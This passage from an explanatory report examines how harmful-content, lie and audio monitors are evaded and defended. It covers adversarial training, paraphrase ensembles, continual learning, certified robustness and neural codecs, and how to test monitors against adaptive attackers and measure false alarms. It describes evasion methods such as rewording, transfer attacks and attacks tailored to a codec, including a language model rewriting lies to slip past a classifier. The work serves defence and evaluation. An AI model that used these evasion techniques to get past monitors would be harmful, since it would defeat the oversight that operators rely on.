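*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other defences on tweets about news events. Journalists had labelled each tweet as a rumour or not. Four attack programs altered the tweets: one misspelled words, one swapped in synonyms, one rephrased passages with a language model, and one made several types of change, starting with the words that mattered most to the classifier. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of altered tweets that the classifier got wrong.

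| Defence | Misspelling | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a fine-tuned BERT model) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| Detect and restore altered words | 32% | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| Language model cleans the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Score several paraphrases | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Score several paraphrases with five models | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

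Both ways of cleaning the text helped against all four attacks, and the language model helped more. Simpler tools work against fewer kinds of evasion. For example, a spelling corrector finds nothing to correct in "I won't be renewing", and Chai and colleagues point out that evaders can avoid whatever pattern a corrector looks for.

Correction can cause false alarms. If a customer mentions a holiday in Cancale, a town in Brittany, the software may change the name to "cancel" and transfer the call. Replacing every Cyrillic lookalike with a Latin letter would also garble messages in Russian.

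### Training on evasions

Adversarial training adds evasive examples, with their correct labels, to the data that the classifier learns from. In its standard form, the training software looks for the model settings θ that

minimise the average, over messages, of max loss(θ, x′, y).

Here y is the correct label, the loss measures how wrong the classifier is, and the maximum is over all permitted versions x′ of a message. An attack program finds an x′ with a high loss, the training software adjusts θ so that the classifier labels it correctly, and the two steps repeat.

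Suppose the phone company adds "I won't be renewing, thanks" to its training data, labelled as coming from a caller who is leaving. The filter may learn a positive weight for "renewing" and start to flag customers who say "I'm renewing today". A model that uses word order could distinguish the two sentences, but it would need examples of both.

Nobody can list every rewording of a sentence, so the classifier learns from the evasions that a particular program finds. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training reduced the mixed attack's success rate only from 75% to 63%. Two more elaborate versions of the method reduced it even less, to 72% and 73%.

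The protection from training can be very narrow. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) disguised toxic and harmless comments from Jigsaw, a public collection, in nine ways, including misspelling, abbreviation and adding distracting text. Classifiers trained on one disguise did well on it but worse on almost all the others, and no better than guessing on many. In *EvoHarmBench*, extra training on real past violations likewise gave little protection against messages that kept changing.

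### Scoring paraphrases with several models

The defence in the last two rows of the table is LLM-SGA, a framework that Chai and colleagues designed to work against any attack that preserves meaning. The open language model Llama writes N paraphrases of each incoming message. A classifier scores the message and all its paraphrases, and the system compares the average score with the threshold.

An evader chooses a wording for its low score, and a paraphrase is likely to lose that wording. Suppose an evasive message scores 0.1 and its four paraphrases score 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The average of all five scores is 0.6, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message.

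Chai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²]

Here σ² is the variance of the scores among messages with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between their average score and the threshold. If the average score for a harmful message is 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and σ is 0.3, eight paraphrases guarantee a correct decision at least 75% of the time, and 17 paraphrases at least 87.5%.

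The guarantee depends on the scores being independent, which is unlikely when one language model writes all the paraphrases and one classifier scores them. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the limit in this example would fall below zero no matter how many paraphrases the system used. The formula also assumes that the incoming message was chosen at random from messages with the same meaning, but the evader chose it for its low score. An evader who knew about the defence could look for a message whose paraphrases also score low.

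An ensemble combines different models, so an evasion has to fool most of them. If five models each missed 30% of evasions independently, a majority of them would miss only 16%. If they all missed the same ones, the ensemble would still miss 30%.

Chai and colleagues' full system, ARHOCD, uses five models and a weighted average:

score = Σ wₘₙ pₘₙ

where pₘₙ is the score that model m gives to version n of the message. A version gets less weight when the models disagree about it, and a model gets less weight when its scores vary a lot between versions. A small neural network refines these weights using labelled examples. Adversarial training then alternates between the five models and the weighting network, with separate data for each.

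The researchers trained ARHOCD on the first three attacks and tested it on the mixed one, which succeeded 13.2% of the time. Most of the protection came from using several models. When the system used only one of the five, the attack succeeded 23–32% of the time, depending on the model. The rate rose from 13.2% to 16.8% without adversarial training, and to only 14.2% without the initial weighting rule.

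A majority vote of five models that failed independently at those rates would fail about 14% of the time, close to the actual result. However, every defence in this comparison faced the same altered tweets, so the attack was not tailored to ARHOCD's combined score. An attacker who could see that score would look for changes that lowered all five models' scores together. Such changes seem common, at least among large language models. In *EvoHarmBench*, about half of the rewrites developed against one leading model also got past another.

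It is also unclear how many of the altered messages were usable evasions. In one example that Chai and colleagues take from earlier research, the attack replaces a sexist insult with "knuckleheads". This removes the reference to women, and a paraphrase cannot restore it.

The defence requires a lot of computation. With ten paraphrases and five models, the system would make 55 classifications for each message, and it would also have to wait for the language model to write the paraphrases. The defence might also backfire on a monitor for lies. Paraphrasing alone made Pfründer and colleagues' classifier miss many lies, so averaging over paraphrases could hide the cues that the monitor relies on.

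### Learning new disguises without forgetting old ones

Evaders change their methods, so operators have to update their classifiers. The simplest way is to train the existing classifier further on each new disguise. But a neural network uses the same weights for all the disguises it has learned, so adjusting them for a new one can make it worse at recognising an old one. Evaders could exploit this by going back to old disguises.

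To measure forgetting, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on their nine disguises one after another, in four different orders. Its final average accuracy across the disguises was 78.3%, compared with 85.9% for a classifier trained on all nine together. Some published methods for reducing forgetting did worse than plain sequential training, and one reached only 63.0%.

ContiGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built for this task, reached 86.5%. It first asks a language model what the disguised comment might mean and whether anything in it suggests toxicity. The classifier converts the comment and the language model's notes into two sets of numbers, x and a, and combines them:

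f = (x + w·a) / (1 + w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the comment and the notes differ. The comment therefore always counts for at least half of the result.

During training, ContiGuard strengthens features that help separate toxic comments from harmless ones and suppresses those that push both verdicts in the same direction. To limit forgetting, it stores a few representative examples of each old disguise and mixes them into later training. It also penalizes the updated classifier for representing these examples differently from how the previous version did.

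ContiGuard had help from a language model and the classifier that learned the disguises together did not, so their scores don't show that learning the disguises in sequence works better. Without the language model's notes, ContiGuard reached 82.0% accuracy, so its other components recovered about half of the 7.6 points lost to sequential training, and the notes made up the rest. Removing the stored examples from the full system lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

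Existing moderation tools classified only 55–65% of the disguised comments correctly. Google's Perspective API reached 64.7% and OpenAI's moderation service 62.5%. This comparison favours ContiGuard because it had trained on the same nine disguises, and it does not show how ContiGuard would handle a new one.

A more realistic test used NoisyHate, a collection of messages disguised by their writers. ContiGuard beat the previous best reported result of 67.2%, but the writers had not been trying to get past ContiGuard, and their disguises were milder than the artificial ones. ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate when trained on only 20–60% of the training data, perhaps because the classifier adapted less to the extreme disguises.

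Operators can save time by leaving out the language model when they check messages. This version of ContiGuard handled about 220 comments a second and still did well on NoisyHate. However, Kang and colleagues describe one disguised insult that it caught at first but missed after learning a later disguise.

Delay is harder to avoid, because somebody has to notice a new disguise before an operator can collect examples of it, and people can keep using it in the meantime. The main experiment used 2,584 labelled training examples of each disguise, although a fifth of that number also worked well.

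### Guarantees against small changes

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a set limit can alter a classifier's output. One way to obtain it is to hide most of a message's words at random many times, classify the remaining words each time, and use the most common result.

Suppose a message has 20 words and each fragment shows two of them. If an evader replaces three words, the chance that a fragment shows at least one of the replacements is

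1 − (17 × 16) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.28.

The other fragments stay the same, so the evader can change at most about 28% of the votes. If 80% of the fragments were originally classified as harmful, more than half still will be, whichever three words the evader replaces. With four replacements, up to 37% of the votes can change and the guarantee no longer holds. Real systems sample the fragments instead of trying them all, so their guarantees have a small chance of error.

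The guarantee limits how much meaning the classifier can detect. A classifier that processes two words at a time will often miss meanings that depend on the whole sentence. Longer fragments capture more of the meaning, but each is more likely to contain a replacement.

Chai and colleagues object that these methods treat all words alike, while attackers concentrate on the most influential ones. That may make the methods less accurate, but the proof above still holds because it applies to any choice of words. In their experiment, two defences that score random variants of a message reduced the mixed attack's success rate from 75% to only 61% and 74%. These figures measure resistance to one attack, not how many messages a proof would cover.

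A limit on the number of changed words also poorly reflects how speakers evade a monitor, because they can express the same meaning in an entirely different sentence. Certification is better suited to an attacker who has to keep most of a fixed text.

### Protecting the audio

Audio defences address tampering with the sound, but they don't stop a speaker from evading the monitor by rephrasing the message.

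One approach is to detect the tampering. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, studied this approach for speaker verification, in which software checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. They added disturbances to recordings, played them through loudspeakers and recorded them again on phones. Against one verifier, the attack succeeded every time as a digital file but only 33.5% of the time after playback. Simulating the playback while calculating the disturbance raised the success rate after playback to 66.9%. Against another verifier, the attack worked every time after playback, even without the simulation.

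Playing a disturbance aloud therefore does not reliably destroy it. However, the conditions favoured the attacker because the phone was 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio.

The researchers trained their detector only on genuine speech. It learns the centre c and radius R of a region that contains genuine recordings, and flags a recording x if

‖f(x) − c‖ > R,

where f(x) is a set of features extracted from the sound. This avoids training the detector on particular attacks, but an unfamiliar genuine recording may also fall outside the region. A simple version trained on audiobooks wrongly flagged 8% of other audiobook recordings and 66% of speech from YouTube.

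The final version of the detector also used genuine YouTube speech in training. At a threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were about equal, both were about 11%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method. But the detector still wrongly flagged 19.9% of the YouTube speech, against 2.6% of the audiobooks. If 10 of 10,000 calls contained an attack and the rest resembled the YouTube speech, it would catch about nine attacks and raise almost 2,000 false alarms. The attacks were also designed to fool the verifiers, not the detector.

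Another approach is to clean the audio before transcribing it. A neural codec compresses speech by replacing its measurements with the nearest entries in a fixed set of codebooks, then rebuilds the sound. Like rounding a number, this can remove small disturbances. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) attacked the speech recogniser Whisper and raised its word error rate from 5% to 38%. Three neural codecs each reduced this to 9–11%. The older MP3 and Opus formats reduced it only to about 19%, and with the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 they caused more errors than the attack did.

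In that test, the attacker ignored the codec. Taking it into account is difficult because a small change in the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, which gives the attacker no clue about which way to push. The attacker can solve this by temporarily replacing the nearest entry with an average of all the entries, weighted by

weight of entry e ∝ exp(−‖r − e‖² / τ),

where r is the measurement and τ controls how strongly the nearest entry dominates. Suppose the entries are 0 and 1 and r is 0.4. The codec outputs 0, and still does if r rises to 0.41. With τ = 0.1, the weighted average is 0.12 and rises as r does, so the attacker can tell which changes help.

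This attack largely removed the advantage of the codec settings that had worked best when the attacker ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues also tried a standard adaptive attack, which calculates how to improve the disturbance as if the codec left the sound unchanged. That attack can make codecs look more robust than they are, so an operator could test a codec against an attacker who knows about it and still choose the wrong setting.

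Adversarial training for speech recognisers has a similar weakness. Organisations often adapt a public recogniser and keep their version private, hoping that this will protect it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) calculated disturbances on public models and used them to attack adapted versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. They reduced it to 27.8% by training the private model on disturbances of this kind and others.

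Training only on disturbances made for the public model gave limited protection against an attacker who knew the defence and trained a similar model to practise on. Nafez and colleagues therefore added disturbances based on both the public and the private models. This improved protection against the informed attacker but reduced it somewhat against the original attack. Another part of their system only partly restored the lost protection.

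### Checks outside the classifier

None of these experiments on text and audio tested a defence against people trying to defeat it. Researchers have tested some checks outside the classifier against people who adapted to them, though mostly in small or indirect studies.

| Check | Closest test | Who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Judging more of a conversation | Levitan's comparison of short stretches with complete answers | Nobody |
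| Follow-up questions | Vrij and colleagues' interviews | Liars who had read about the method, often without understanding it well |
| Outside evidence | The 2016 experiment on the Strategic Use of Evidence | Liars who knew how the method worked |
| Limits on attempts | Pfründer and colleagues' rewriting task | A language model and people, with up to ten attempts |
| Human review | Kleinberg and colleagues' readers | A language model that knew how the readers would judge |

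A monitor that judges a whole conversation can recognise a suspicious sequence of statements, even if each one could be innocent in another conversation. For example, a caller might say they work for the bank, then that the customer's account is in danger, then that the money has to move today. Levitan's classifiers also did better on complete answers than on short stretches of speech, but nobody was trying to evade them.

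A longer conversation gives someone trying to evade a monitor more chances to make a mistake. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each of ten harmful messages, it would catch at least one 89% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because wording that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. False alarms would also add up. With an independent 1% false alarm rate per message, the monitor would flag almost 10% of innocent ten-message conversations. Waiting until the end of a call also reduces the chance of stopping a payment.

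Follow-up questions leave a speaker on the phone little time to prepare an answer or consult a language model. The interview experiments give some support for this idea, but human interviewers asked the questions. Having a monitor choose the questions is a plausible extension of that research, though it would also take up honest people's time.

Checking statements against outside evidence has the strongest support, because knowing the method only partly helped liars in the 2016 experiment. A bank could compare a caller's story with payment records, and an insurer could ask to see a receipt. Rewording the story does not change those records. However, the operator needs a right to use the records.

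An operator can give evaders less feedback by hiding scores and reasons, delaying decisions or allowing few attempts. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, a limit of one attempt would have stopped some of the lies that the language model rewrote, but more than half would still have passed. Evaders can also get around these limits by opening several accounts or practising on a similar model. Limiting feedback would also make it harder for honest users to understand and correct a wrong decision.

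Human reviewers, especially those from the intended audience, can recognise many disguised insults that software misses. They are much less useful for detecting lies. In the study of people's weekly plans, judges who could overrule an algorithm made its results worse.

Which messages reviewers see matters as much as how skilled they are. If they see only what the monitor has flagged, they can clear innocent people but will never see a successful evasion. Checking user reports and a random sample of unflagged messages would expose some evasions and supply the labelled examples that systems such as ContiGuard need.

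## How should a monitor be tested, and what is its score worth?

Most of the defences in the last section were tested against attacks that weren't designed to beat them, so they may work less well once evaders adapt. A better test gives the attacker a stated goal, knowledge of the monitor and a fixed number of attempts, and then checks what got through. Even a monitor that does well in a test can flag mostly innocent people if few of the people it monitors are doing anything wrong.

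### Who is the attacker?

The tester should first state what the evader wants and knows. A fraudster may need to get only one large payment past a bank, while a spammer needs a steady share of messages to get through. Either might know the monitor's cues, see its scores, see only its decisions or know nothing except its purpose. If the tester doesn't state this, readers may assume that a monitor which resisted guesswork would also resist an evader who could test messages against it. In Lowd and Meek's tests, a maximum entropy filter was harder to evade by guesswork than a naive Bayes filter, but easier to evade for attackers who got feedback.

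Next, the tester fixes the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and feedback can make later ones better. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised a language model's success with lies from 54% to 91%. A test that allows one attempt therefore overstates how well a monitor works when its users can try again. Reporting the success rate after every attempt lets an operator see how often users would succeed if they were limited to, for example, three attempts.

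### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

Research on image classifiers shows that, without such a test, a classifier can seem more accurate under attack than it is. Hummel and colleagues trained a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.6% accuracy. A single-step attack on the images lowered this to 60.2%. A stronger attack, which took 20 smaller steps but had the same limit on how much it could change each pixel, lowered it to 32.5%. Anyone who tried only the single-step attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by almost 28 percentage points.

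Hummel and colleagues then added a simple defence that rounded every pixel to one of 16 shades, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.6%. However, they had calculated the altered images for the network without the rounding. An attacker who took the rounding into account might have removed some or all of the improvement. The researchers present the defence only as an illustration.

Published defences have often failed in this way. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that a tester has to tailor the attack to each defence rather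 than just run a standard attack program.

Attacks on language work differently, so these failure rates do not apply to speech monitors. But testers of text defences can make the same mistake. Chai and colleagues compared text defences without testing any of them against an attack designed for it.

A tester who uses several attacks should also count the messages that at least one of them gets past the monitor. Suppose two attacks each get 40 of 100 messages through, and no message gets through with both. An evader who can try both attacks will get 80 through, but a report that gives only the highest success rate of any single attack will show 40%.

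### Checking the meaning and testing transfer

People from the intended audience should then read the messages that passed, without seeing the originals, and say what they mean.

A test that doesn't check whether altered messages keep their meaning can make a monitor look worse than it is, because it will count unintelligible messages as successful evasions. Using software for this check can make the monitor look better than it is, because the software may reject rewrites that people still understand, as Jian and colleagues found.

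Transfer needs a separate test, in which the tester develops evasions against another model and tries them unchanged on the monitor. Without this test, a strict limit on attempts may look more effective than it is, since an evader can practise on another model as often as they like. In Jian and colleagues' transfer test, about half of the rewrites still worked.

### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

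A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false alarm rate. The tester should set the threshold using innocent messages from the setting where the monitor will be used, for example so that it flags 1% of them. The tester should then keep that threshold fixed while measuring recall on ordinary violations and on evasive ones.

A monitor's recall does not show how often it flags harmless speech. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*) tested PolyGuard, an open moderation model, on English hate speech that contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. It missed only 0.7% of the hateful statements but flagged 60.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless statements came from a test suite designed to resemble hate speech, so the false positive rate in ordinary conversation would probably be much lower.

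Limiting the false alarm rate can change which systems look useful. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises an audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors of machine-written text. When the auditors limited the rate to 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still detect such text.

Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many legitimate messages. The spam filter that Hummel and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 2 of 487 legitimate messages, or 0.4%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. On a service that carries a million legitimate messages a day, that would mean about 1,000 to 15,000 false alarms daily.

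### How many flags are correct?

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies. It catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 54% of the truthful statements. That makes 40 lies and 513 truths flagged, so only 7.2% of its flags are correct. If liars then rewrite their statements to evade the monitor and it catches only 55% of the lies, the share of correct flags falls to 5.1%, compared with 5% for flagging statements at random.

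| | Original lies | Rewritten lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 27.5 |
| Truthful statements flagged, out of 950 | 513 | 513 |
| Share of flagged statements that are lies | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Share of unflagged statements that are lies | 2.2% | 4.9% |

The recall and false alarm rates are those of the bag-of-words classifier in the lie-rewriting study by Kleinberg and colleagues, and the 5% share of lies is an assumption. About half of the statements in their test were lies, so 62% of the classifier's flags were correct before the targeted rewriting and 53% afterwards. The classifier therefore looks far more useful in the study than it would where lies are rare.

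For any monitor,

share of flags that are correct = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)],

where r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, which is the share of all statements that are lies. Dividing r by f shows how much a flag should change anybody's mind. Before the rewriting, a flag multiplied the odds that a statement was a lie by 0.80/0.54, or about 1.5. Afterwards it multiplied them by 1.02, so a flag told the operator almost nothing.

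A better classifier helps, but less than its accuracy suggests. The fine-tuned model in the same study also caught 80% of the original lies and wrongly flagged 24% of the true stories. If 5% of stories were lies, about 15% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct while still catching 80% of lies, it would have to wrongly flag only about 4% of true stories.

A monitor whose flags are mostly wrong can still save work if somebody checks them. The 553 flagged statements contain 40 lies, compared with about 28 in 553 statements chosen at random. After the rewriting, checking the flagged statements would be no better than checking a random selection. People often cannot recognise a lie by reading it, so a reviewer would need other evidence to find even those 40.

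### False alarms for people who evade nothing

An overall false alarm rate is an average, and some honest people face a much higher one. If 5% of the statements in each of two groups are lies, a monitor might catch 80% of them in both groups but also flag 10% of the honest statements in the first group and 20% in the second. About 30% of its flags would then be correct for the first group and 17% for the second. A reviewer who trusts every flag equally will wrongly suspect people in the second group more often.

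People who quote abuse to object to it are one such group. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested systems on replies that challenged hateful statements, often by repeating some of their words. Google's Perspective API flagged 20% of these replies as hate speech, based on its toxicity score, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. GPT-4 also wrongly classified 10% of replies to misinformation as misinformation. It made more of these errors when it had failed, in a separate task, to recognise that the writer was only mentioning the harmful words. Instructions that explained the difference between using and mentioning such words reduced the errors.

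Newer models can do worse. Sabadin and colleagues found that a small moderation model released in 2025 flagged 64–66% of replies to hate speech and 52% of statements in which people used a reclaimed slur, such as "queer", about themselves or their friends. However, its developers built it to check requests to AI systems, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors have ties to a company that develops a different kind of detector and would benefit if others accepted their criticism, but they used public test material and published the outputs.

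Merely discussing a group can raise a score. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one partly synthetic collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

Dialect can have a similar effect. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data, because they called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that an open toxicity model still gave text in African American English scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American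 English. The effect on false alarms depends on the threshold. If two harmless texts scored 0.10 and 0.18, a threshold of 0.5 would flag neither, but a threshold of 0.15 would flag the second.

A monitor can also miss more harmful content when it is written in a dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) used five non-standard dialects of English to test filters that check requests to image generators. One filter flagged too many harmless requests, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many harmful ones.

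The clearest measurements of how monitors treat people writing in a second language come from detectors of machine-written text, which an operator might add to catch rewritten lies. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays machine-written, but made almost no errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. They tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and learners use a smaller range of words. The detectors flagged fewer of the learners' essays as machine-written after ChatGPT made the vocabulary sound more native.

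This bias depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by learners of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. The bias may also depend on length. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers of English only for texts under 300 words. Most of what people say in a conversation is shorter than that, so the gap may also affect speech monitors.

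Lie detectors may have a similar problem. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) warns that cues to lying differ between languages and cultures, and that the awkwardness of speaking a second language can distort judgements. For example, using "I" less often is a sign of deception in English, but a monitor relying on this might misjudge someone who had learned to speak more impersonally.

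Measuring these differences takes care, because chance alone will make some groups look worse than others. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten groups all have a true error rate of 10%, and the tester has 100 messages from each, the best and worst measured rates will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Detecting one group with a true rate of 20% takes about 200 messages per group, and detecting one at 15% takes about 800.

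The tester should also report missed violations for each group. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless statements and missed 16% of the hateful ones, and both error rates were higher than in English. Changing the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other. Native speakers were much better than PolyGuard at telling hateful Arabic statements from harmless ones, so an operator could send uncertain cases to them.

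### What does a falling flag rate mean?

Once a monitor is in use, the operator sees how many messages it flags but not how many violations it misses. Suppose a bank monitors 10,000 calls a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. The monitor catches 80% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so it flags 495 calls in total. The next month it flags only 295. Three different events could have caused this fall.

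| Event | Fraudulent calls on monitored lines | Recall | Flags | Fraudulent calls per 1,000 unflagged | Fraud attempts on all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first month) | 500 | 80% | 495 | 11 | 500 |
| Half of the fraud stops | 250 | 80% | 295 | 5 | 250 |
| Fraudsters evade the monitor | 500 | 40% | 295 | 31 | 500 |
| Half of the fraud moves to a messaging app | 250 | 80% | 295 | 5 | 500 |

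These figures are invented, but they illustrate which audits would help. Checking a random sample of 1,000 unflagged calls would probably reveal the evasion, because the sample would contain about 31 fraudulent calls instead of 5. The sample could not show whether the rest of the fraud had stopped or moved elsewhere. For that, the bank would need records from outside the monitored lines, such as customers' reports of fraud on any channel.

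The sample is useful only if somebody can tell which calls were fraudulent. The bank could wait a few months and see which customers reported losses, although some victims never report them.

A software update to the monitor may also have lowered the number of flags without any change in what callers do. The bank could test this by running the same stored calls through the old and new versions. Or the callers may have switched to a language that the monitor handles badly. Sabadin and colleagues tested a word list on Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, as it often is online, but the list's Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script. The list flagged none of the statements, harmless or hateful. An operator who looked only at false alarms would have concluded that it treated Hindi speakers better than anyone else.

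A second, unannounced monitor could give early warning of evasion. If people have learned to evade the main monitor, the second should start to flag more of the messages that the main one passes. The operator should look for a change in how often the monitors disagree, because some disagreement is normal. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same sentences and found only partial agreement (κ between 0.30 and 0.60), as their developers had different ideas of what to flag. No change would be only weak evidence that nobody is evading the main monitor, because many evasions that work on one monitor also work on another.

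A steady flag rate is not reassuring either if most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, targeted rewriting reduced the lies caught from 40 to about 28, but the total number of flags fell only from 553 to about 541. An operator watching the total would probably attribute the 2% drop to chance.
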